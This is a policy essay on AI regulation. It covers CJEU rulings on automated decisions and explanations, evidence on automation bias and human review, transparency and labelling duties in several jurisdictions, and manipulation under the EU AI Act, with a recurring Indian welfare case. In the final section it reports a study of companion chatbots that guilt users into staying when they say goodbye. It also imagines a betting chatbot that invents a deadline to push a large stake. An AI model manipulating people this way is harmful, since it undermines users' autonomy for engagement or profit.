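The CJEU judges examined three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. On the third condition, they relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is therefore an automated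 decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. The judges also held that the prohibition applies even if the person never invokes it.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the judgment as the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. The judgment rules out one kind of nominal oversight, because a bank employee's signature on the refusal does not take the score outside Article 22 if the score in practice settled the matter. By the same reasoning, a flag from Samagra Vedika would count as a decision if officials almost always followed it. But the Court did not specify how closely a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it, and it left the German court to decide whether a German law on scoring provided a valid exception. A lender could also try to escape the prohibition by having its staff depart from the score more often, whether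 or not their departures were sound.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that this would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise draft from the Council in early 2026 appeared to drop the change. The German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their position on the data package on 21 October 2026. They still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament.

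### How other texts word the duty

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation takes a wider view of oversight, which includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as supervision by individuals. It asks states to ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity. People may cede control to a system in limited contexts because the system works better, but the choice must remain theirs. As a rule, they should not cede decisions about life and death.

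China's Ethical Norms of the same year go further in one respect, calling for humans to have full power to make their own decisions, for AI to remain under human control at all times, and for humans to bear ultimate responsibility. Their freedoms to refuse or leave a service do much less for a person whom an agency has judged with software she never chose than for someone using an app. Bee could hardly leave the interaction, and the norms provide no procedure for reviewing a decision. China's binding Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, comes closer to the GDPR by letting people refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it has a major effect on their rights and interests.

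South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to have people manage and supervise high-impact AI, to plan how they will manage risk and protect users, and to keep records of what they have done. As in the EU, the AI law mainly creates duties for companies, while a separate data protection law lets individuals refuse certain fully automated decisions. Malaysia has a proposal for a right to human review.

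Governments therefore impose duties on companies and give people a right to review. The duties do little unless a regulator checks on the companies. The right helps only people who know a machine was involved and have the time and confidence to complain; Bee, for example, needed a non-profit's help.

### Do overseers catch the mistakes?

Some of the clearest experiments on automation bias have tested doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

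Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with 85% for the other group. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients, but its result agrees with older research on automation. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) summarises that research, which found that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and that training alone does not prevent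 it. Explanations are not a sure remedy either. In a 2021 experiment cited in the same work, they made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

People can also trust a system too little. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) cites studies in which people preferred human forecasts to more accurate algorithmic ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research in which Kentucky judges first adjusted to the recommendations of a tool that scored defendants' risk, then gradually returned to their old habits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Designers may therefore be able to reduce the bias by changing these conditions, but a result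 about mammograms can't be assumed to apply to food cards.

Discrimination is harder for an overseer to spot than a wrong diagnosis. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, reports a study of 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran the study. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either discriminatory or programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the outcome. In later interviews, participants said they had put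 their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Discrimination is hard to detect by reviewing applications one at a time, because a single rejection rarely looks discriminatory. The pattern shows up only across hundreds of decisions, which the overseer of an individual case never sees together. Detecting it requires someone who has statistics on all those decisions.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The combination tended to outperform both the person and the AI when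 the person was better at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Those averages do not show that oversight is useless. Most of the experiments tested people who used AI as an adviser rather than people who supervised it, and a welfare office may have to involve people anyway. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they used much weaker AI systems than today's. If anything, stronger systems make human error correction less promising, because human involvement should make results worse on more tasks.

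### When review adds errors

A little algebra shows how a reasonably good reviewer can do harm. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Two kinds of mistake remain after review, the errors she missed and the errors she introduced:

error after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

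Suppose a human reviewer corrects 70% of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct outputs. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, it makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions. The reviewer corrects 350 of these and misses 150, but also overturns 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions. That leaves 435 errors, so the error rate falls from 5% to 4.35%.

If the same reviewer checks a better system, with an error rate of 1%, she corrects 70 of the 100 wrong decisions and misses 30. She also overturns 297 of the 9,900 correct decisions. That leaves 327 wrong decisions, so her review more than triples the error rate, from 1% to 3.27%.

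Review reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*f* + *d*), which for this reviewer is about 4.1%. At an error rate of 1%, she would have to overturn fewer than about one in 140 correct decisions to reduce errors. In practice, *d* and *f* also change with the system. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it then makes sense for people to direct their attention elsewhere. If the reviewer approves everything, *d* and *f* are both zero and the error rate does not change. A regulator who sees that officials almost never overrule a system can't tell from this alone whether the system is excellent or the officials are approving its decisions without checking them.

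The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is often wrong. When the state refuses a food card by mistake, a family goes hungry, whereas when it grants one by mistake, the state gives away some rice. If the reviewer looks only at refusals, and 1% of them are mistaken, she is worth having as long as a wrongful refusal is more than about 4.2 times as bad as a wrongful approval. Many people would put the ratio much higher.

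The result also depends on which cases she reviews. If a screening tool picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions as doubtful, and these contain 80 of the 100 errors, she corrects 56 of them and wrongly overturns about 28 correct decisions. Adding the 24 errors she misses and the 20 she never sees gives a total of about 72, compared with 100 without her and 327 when she reviewed everything. Sterz and colleagues describe a related method that researchers have tested, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that is very likely to include the right one. If the set has one member, the decision goes through automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this made the joint decisions more accurate.

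The same calculation works for the two-person check on face matches. If each checker catches 70% of false matches and they judge independently, only 9% of false matches get past both. Because both must confirm a match, they also reject almost 6% of true matches, compared with 3% for one checker. That is a good trade for a person who might be arrested. But two people looking at the same pair of photographs will often make the same mistake, so the real protection is probably smaller.

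### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, drew a harsher conclusion from the evidence. He examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that they share two flaws. People are unable to do what the policies ask of them, and by assuming otherwise, the policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). A government that would struggle to defend its software can point to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame rather than the agency that bought the software or the company that sold it.

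Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision at all and give evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before going ahead. This reverses the usual order, in which the government adopts the system first and trusts the overseer to deal with its faults.

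One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught the errors of automated systems, and others that identify what helps them do so. On this view, oversight fails because of bad conditions, such as time pressure, conflicting roles and unusable interfaces, and lawmakers should specify better ones. This is a fair point about what oversight could achieve, but it does not answer Green's point about what governments actually do. Until an agency has tested its overseers, it has no grounds for assuming they are effective. Those who advocate testing compliance through experiments have in effect accepted half of Green's proposal.

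Others hope to improve the overseers themselves. Crafa and Scantamburlo ran guided group discussions of ethical risks with a company, a team of researchers and a class of students. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) propose that schools and professional courses teach oversight as a general skill. The first project tested feasibility and the second is theoretical, so neither shows that trained people catch more errors.

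A better reply is that institutional oversight is not enough on its own either. If an independent body had examined Samagra Vedika, found an error rate of 2% and approved it, Bee's husband would still have been in the 2%. An official would still have had to look at her papers. Approval in advance can also legitimise a system, so that official might have been even less willing to believe her.

Green's claim that oversight rules legitimize governments' use of software is harder to test than his claim that human overseers do the job badly, because it depends on what governments would have done without the rules. They might have dropped the software or used it with no human involved. Either way, under a baseline, a government should get no credit for oversight until it can show what its overseers have caught.

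### Three purposes

If oversight served only to correct errors, the purpose discussed so far, it would be a poor candidate for a non-negotiable principle. Whether review reduces errors depends on *e*, *d* and *f*, and a government with an accurate enough system could reasonably ask to drop the review. But people also want oversight for two other reasons, and both still apply when the error rate falls.

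One purpose of oversight is accountability. When a decision does serious harm, somebody should have to answer for it, and a machine cannot. Oversight serves this purpose only if the person who answers had a real choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had been given no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The study measured how people felt, not whether they were responsible, but an overseer who feels unconnected to the outcome is unlikely to guard against it. An organisation may still blame an overseer who had no real choice. Kandikatla and Radeljić discuss the "moral crumple zone", a term for people who absorb the blame for a system's failures as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A rule should therefore also make the agency and the supplier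 answerable, each for what it controlled.

The other purpose is respect for the person judged. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people express their point of view and contest the decision, but it doesn't promise accuracy. Someone who loses her benefits may want a person to hear her out, consider her circumstances and be able to change the result, even if the software is right 99 times out of 100. Critics can answer that the state best respects a hungry family by getting the decision right, and that a sympathetic official who makes more mistakes serves them worse. This objection is strong against compulsory review of every case but much weaker against review on request, because the person affected then decides whether she wants it.

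Review on request also gives officials a better chance of telling a wrong decision from a right one, because a person who complains usually brings new information. An official who goes through 10,000 files works with the same records as the software. Bee brought proof that the car belonged to somebody else, which was not in her file.

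## Transparency: who must be told what

Bismillah Bee could bring that proof only because she had tracked down the car's registration number. Outside experts wanted Samagra Vedika's source code, which would not have helped her. A rule requiring only that "the system must be transparent" would not have specified which of these the state had to release, or to whom.

Laws on AI transparency contain four different duties, each with its own audience:

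- **Notice** tells people that they are dealing with an AI system.
- **Marking** tells anyone who comes across a picture, recording or text that AI produced it.
- **Explanation** tells the person affected by a decision how the system contributed to it.
- **Disclosure** tells regulators, customers or the public how a company built and tested a system.

All four differ from interpretability, which is insight into how a model's internal workings produce its output. Researchers might, for example, look for the parts of a neural network that respond to a particular concept. A company could have this insight and keep it secret, or publish its test results without having it. Posidex's engineers probably understood their name-matching software quite well, though outside experts could not examine it. Interpretability matters most for explanation, because a company can't honestly explain a system it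 does not understand.

The table shows when each duty started, or is due to start, in four places.

| Duty | EU | China | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | August 2026 | January 2023, for chatbots that imitate people | January 2026 | 2019 for bots that deceive buyers or voters; January 2026 for companion chatbots |
| Marking | August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | September 2025 in its current form | January 2026 | August 2026, for images, video and audio |
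| Explanation | 2018 for fully automated decisions; the AI Act's wider right depends on rules that start in December 2027 | November 2021 | March 2024, for fully automated decisions | January 2027 |
| Disclosure | August 2025 for general-purpose models; December 2027 for most high-risk systems | March 2022, mainly to the regulator | January 2026, to the ministry | January 2026 |

### Notice

Under the AI Act, a company that provides a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are talking to AI by the time the conversation starts. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text, waives the duty if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are talking to AI. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless members of the public use them to report a crime. According to the European Commission's *Transparency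 obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty covers only a genuine two-way exchange in which the AI communicates directly with the person, which excludes software that works in the background. Article 50 would therefore not have required anyone to tell Bee that Samagra Vedika existed.

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers more products. Companies must tell users in advance that a service relies on generative or high-impact AI. Once the grace period ends, companies that fail to do so can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars). But the notice goes to users, whom the Act distinguishes from "affected persons". If a bank buys a lending tool, the bank is the user and the loan applicant is the affected person.

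California began with a 2019 law that forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A newer California law on companion chatbots requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, and a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors. The Council of Europe's Convention, which is not yet in force, requires states only to "seek to ensure" that people are told they are interacting with an AI system, as appropriate for the context.

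### Marking

The AI Act requires the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video to put a machine-readable mark in the output. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial, in a way they can notice without special tools. The same duty applies to AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. A spell-check does not count as review. For an obviously satirical or fictional work, a discreet disclosure is enough.

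Fines for breaking these rules can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The largest gap is private use. The European Commission confirms that the Act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake of a neighbour and posts it on social media without any professional purpose. The file should still contain the tool's mark, but the person who posts it does not have to tell viewers anything.

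China's labelling measures involve more parties. The service that generates the content must add a visible or audible label where the public could be misled, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label identifies the service provider and gives the content a reference number. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms then check uploads. They label content as AI-generated if the metadata shows that AI made it, "possibly" AI-generated if there is no such metadata but the user declares it, and "suspected" if the platform merely detects traces of AI. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

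The platform checks address a weakness in marking, because a screenshot can leave out the metadata. California addresses the same problem by requiring large providers to offer a free tool that lets anyone test whether an image, video or recording came from their system. Article 8 of the Convention, as LexBlog reproduces it, also covers identifying AI-generated content, but again leaves the method to each state.

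### Explanation and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

A mobile phone operator refused a contract for 10 euros a month to an Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that this information was a trade secret.

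A court ruled for CK in 2019, but she got nothing because the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the agency had already told her enough. The agency had said it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had given her a score that suggested very good credit. That score was hard to reconcile with a refusal over 10 euros a month. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information was true.

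The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirms that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The main purpose of this right is to let them express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex the system, so that people can understand which of their data it used. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient.

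The Court suggests, as one example of a sufficient explanation, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose an agency gives everyone 500 points, subtracts 60 for each unpaid bill and adds 5 for each year at the current address, and a phone company requires 480 for a contract. An applicant with one unpaid bill and two years at her address scores 450. The agency could tell her that without the bill she would have scored 510 and got the contract. She can then check whether the bill is hers. The agency could also truthfully tell her that she would have reached 480 after another six years at the same address, but that would give her nothing to contest.

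The agency can produce both statements by changing one entry and running the model again, without needing to understand how the model works internally. This makes the method practical even for complex models. But the company can choose which change to mention, and it may prefer one that does not invite a complaint. The Court limits this choice somewhat by requiring that people can understand which data the system used. A baseline should go further and require the company to name the data that counted most against the person. The GDPR also gives her the right to see her data and check that they are correct, so she can compare the explanation with the record.

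The Court also held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because a state cannot settle the balance in advance for every case. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. In a case like Bee's, an authority might release the car's registration number but withhold the real owner's name and address.

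So the Court always requires secret details to be disclosed to the authority, but not always to the person. This is a promising structure for a baseline. Under it, a vendor like Posidex could still object to publishing its source code, but it would have to give the information to the body judging the objection. The weakness is that CK must trust this body to notice if the company's account is false, whereas the Vienna court had wanted her to be able to check for herself.

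The right that CK won applies to fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act is wider in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide them. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 86 matters only for people who cannot rely on the GDPR. That would still be a large group, including anyone refused by an official who really considered the software's recommendation before deciding.

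It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the amended timetable leaves Article 86 under the general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and those rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses it covers. A company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

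Outside the EU, China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests. South Korea's data protection law gives people a similar right for fully automated decisions. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses to explain the logic of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans.

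### Disclosure of how a system was built and tested

Article 13 of the AI Act, often cited as the Act's transparency rule, covers what providers of high-risk systems must tell deployers. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could lower that accuracy, foreseeable risks, and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to store and interpret the logs. A welfare office might learn from them that a matching tool makes more mistakes with common surnames, but Article 13 would not give the people being assessed a right to read them.

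Buyers could use such a document. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations use AI in their core business. Ten raised the problem of relying on "blind faith" that suppliers comply with the rules, and 13 called explainability a key challenge. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own networks, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

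Since August 2025, the EU has required makers of general-purpose models to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, and to publish a summary of the content used for training. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

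California requires more public disclosure. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a summary of their training data. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. In China, companies disclose mainly to the government. Services that could influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, and generative AI companies must explain their training data to officials during inspections. The public can see a short version of the algorithm filings.

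The Convention's official commentary allows for all these arrangements. The Council of Europe says a system's operation should be understandable to "appropriate artificial intelligence actors" and, where necessary, to other stakeholders. Security, commercial and intellectual property considerations can limit disclosure of the algorithm's details. A state could meet this standard through confidential filings to a regulator while telling the public very little.

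Companies disclose little voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. The average was about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. They reported many test results, but none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved the problems or had seen them before.

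The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the new edition has stricter criteria for several indicators, and it also added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, which the stricter criteria could explain. Mistral's loss of 37 is harder to interpret because the researchers had to gather information about the company themselves, and companies that write their own reports score higher. Meta's loss of 29 is better evidence of a real drop in disclosure. In 2024, AI21 Labs, which scores well overall, published the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not.

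Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that companies' scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index mainly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. If so, a voluntary norm will produce a few highly transparent companies like IBM and leave the others unchanged. However, the Index only measures whether information is public, so it can't show whether anyone uses it.

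### Do labels and explanations work?

Early research on AI labels found that they made people more sceptical but no more discerning. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported an experiment with almost 5,000 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when a label said that AI had written them, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a human had written them.

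Newer experiments cast doubt on whether labels protect people from persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages on public policies. The researchers told some participants that an AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions shifted.

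That result is less damaging than it looks, because the label told people the truth and they believed it. If the message contained a good argument, the reader had no reason to reject it because of who wrote it. Deepfakes are a harder case. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants a fake video of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many of those who received a warning and believed it still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt. A fake confession is worthless as evidence, so the warning failed to serve its purpose.

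Labels also affect how people see unlabelled content. Suppose 20 of 100 videos are AI fakes and 14 of them are labelled. Of the 86 unlabelled videos, 6 are fake. That is 7%, down from 20% without labels, so viewers are right to trust an unlabelled video more. But people who intend to deceive have the strongest reason to remove labels, so the 6 unlabelled fakes are likely to include the most harmful ones. Labelling therefore works better as a convention among honest publishers than as a defence against fraud.

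The evidence on explanations is similar. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Those who could see exactly how the model calculated its estimates were better at predicting its estimates, but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded these participants.

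Explanations help when they make the answer easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported experiments in which people solved mazes with advice from an AI system. Participants followed bad advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, reports a similar result from an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong, but participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

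This suggests judging an explanation by whether the person can act on it. Bee could have done nothing with "Your household profile indicates that you are ineligible", but a registration number would have led her directly to the incorrect record. Explanations may also help affected people more than they help professional reviewers, because people know their own lives well. However, researchers have mostly tested explanations on people who were judging someone or something else.

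### Seeing a system and holding it to account

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, argue that people who call for transparency assume too quickly that anyone who can see inside a system can also hold it to account. Three of the ten limits they list bear directly on the four duties. Disclosure changes nothing if its recipients have no power over the organisation. An organisation can hide what matters by releasing so much material that nobody can find it. People can also see a system without understanding it, especially when it keeps changing and its behaviour depends partly on its users. They would rather look across the whole arrangement of software, staff, rules and incentives than inside the code.

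The Telangana case supports them. The source code would have shown how the software compared names, but not how officials used the results. Bee still had no card after she had found the relevant facts.

One reply is that publicity can give people power where the law gives them none. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests showing that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. They named the three companies whose products they tested. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests in 2019, all three had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17 and 31 percentage points. Two companies that the first study had left out still had error rates of 22% and 31% for that group. The comparison covers only five companies, and all of them may have been improving anyway,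 but it suggests that embarrassment leads firms that care about their reputation to fix their products.

This reply supports part of the argument it answers, because the researchers tested the software from outside and published the results. That is closer to what Ananny and Crawford recommend than to opening the code. The reply also depends on the company having customers to lose, whereas a poor widow cannot go to another food office.

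A stronger reply is that the argument defeats transparency as a general ideal but not as a set of specific duties. CK asked only why one company had rated her badly, and she had the backing of an authority and a court. Each duty therefore needs a power attached to it. The person who receives an explanation needs a way to contest the decision, and the regulator who receives a test report needs the power to withdraw the system.

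### A fully disclosed system that nobody can contest

If transparency has value only through such powers, it is an odd choice for a non-negotiable principle. To separate transparency from those powers, suppose a welfare office publishes its code, test results and error rate, and sends every refused applicant a clear letter with the exact record that counted against her. There is no appeal, and officials do not read replies. A woman learns that she has lost her rice because of a car that belongs to a stranger, and that the decision will not change.

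She is better off than someone who gets no letter, because she can tell her neighbours that she did not cheat, show the letter to a journalist, or vote against the government. Even if she could do none of these things, she would know the truth about something important in her life, and the office would have treated her as someone to whom it owes reasons. Some Kantian philosophers would say that this matters in itself, whether or not she can use the information. But it seems a small consolation, and she might fairly regard the letter as an insult.

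Suppose an office publishes nothing, but any refused applicant can have a competent official investigate her case from the beginning and correct it. Most people would probably choose this office for themselves, so most of the value of explanation and disclosure lies in what people can do with the information. The Court of Justice of the EU reasons similarly when it derives CK's right to an explanation from her right to contest the decision.

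People still need explanations, because the secret office works only if its officials are honest and thorough, and an outsider cannot know whether they are. In practice, people can rarely contest a reason they have not been told. A government could therefore justify withholding an explanation only if people had another way to find and correct errors, and it is hard to think of one that does not involve telling someone the reason.

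Notice has a better claim than the other three duties to matter for its own sake. Suppose a lonely man writes every evening to a friend he met online, and the friend is a chatbot. The conversations do him good and he never finds out. He has no decision to contest and has suffered no harm apart from the deception. Many people would still say that the company wronged him, because he would not have confided in the chatbot if he had known what it was. Notice is also the easiest of the four duties to meet, though, and the least useful for someone like Bee.

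### Labels for the public and labels for the state

China and the EU both require labels on AI-generated content, but they differ greatly in how much they control what people may publish. A critic could argue that China's labels serve censorship rather than transparency. The Ministry of Public Security is one of the four bodies that issued the labeling measures, and China's rules on synthetic media also require services to verify their users' identities. Users may request a file without a visible label, but the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Combined with the provider's code in the hidden label, these records could help officials trace a satirical video to its maker.

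A pensioner in Chengdu who sees a visible "AI-generated" label under a video of a doctor selling pills still learns the same useful fact as a pensioner in Lyon, regardless of who wrote the rule. Governments also have ordinary reasons to trace content, such as catching the people who sell the pills.

The four transparency duties all give information about a system to those who are exposed to it or have to supervise it, and the information comes from those who build or use it. Tracing falls outside these duties because it gives the state information about ordinary users. A baseline could therefore count China's visible labels as compliance and leave the identity records to the rules on privacy and free expression. The AI Act requires a mark showing that content is artificial but does not require the mark to identify the user, although the technology would allow a European government to require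 that too.

The other danger is a false label. Suppose a resident films a flooded underpass where people have drowned, and the platform's detector marks the video as "suspected" AI. Viewers dismiss it, and the officials responsible for the drains face less scrutiny. This can happen without anyone intending to censor the video. In 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label after photographers complained that it had appeared on real photographs with minor edits. Where the state also controls the platforms, false labelling can be deliberate, and the label then fails the definition of transparency because the information is untrue. Like Bee at the food office, the resident needs someone with the power to look at her evidence and correct the mistake.

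## Protection of human agency

An AI system can steer people even when they know it is an AI and can switch it off. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 conversations in which users of popular AI companion apps said goodbye. In about four in ten, the chatbot replied with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with American adults, such messages raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People kept writing out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

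Human agency is easy to confuse with freedom of choice, oversight and autonomy. Someone who stays in an app out of guilt still has freedom of choice, because nobody stops her from closing it, and a modest kind of oversight, because she can switch it off. But she may lack autonomy, which concerns whether her aims are really her own. Agency requires both autonomy and the means to act. A prisoner who wants to go home, for example, can have aims that are entirely his own but lack the means to pursue them.

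Official documents often combine human agency with oversight. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, which PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes, made them a single requirement. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) describes agency as people's ability to shape an AI system's results instead of passively receiving them. That description fits a designer who edits an AI-generated drawing, but not the app user, because the system is shaping her.

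Protecting agency involves three layers. The first is freedom from manipulation and coercion. The second is the skills and options people need in order to choose. Bismillah Bee, for instance, lacked options even though nobody had manipulated her. The third is a population's collective power over its institutions, which no individual can secure alone.

### Manipulation and the harm threshold

The EU AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to make one they would not otherwise have made. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur,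 states that the ban applies only if all these conditions are met. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a company cannot avoid the ban by denying that it meant to manipulate anyone.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. It does not list loneliness or grief, though a court might read "social situation" broadly enough to include them.

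If a betting app's chatbot invents a deadline and talks a man into staking 10,000 euros of his savings, that probably meets the ban's threshold of significant harm. If the same trick gets a million people to stake two euros each, no single person has suffered significant harm. The ban also mentions harm to groups, but it is unclear from the text whether a regulator may add up small losses.

This gap matters less for purchases, because EU consumer law already forbids misleading commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm. But consumer law does not protect political opinions. If a chatbot deceives a woman into changing her vote, she loses no money and her health does not suffer, so a regulator would struggle to show significant harm, although anyone who values agency for its own sake would say the manipulation itself harmed her.

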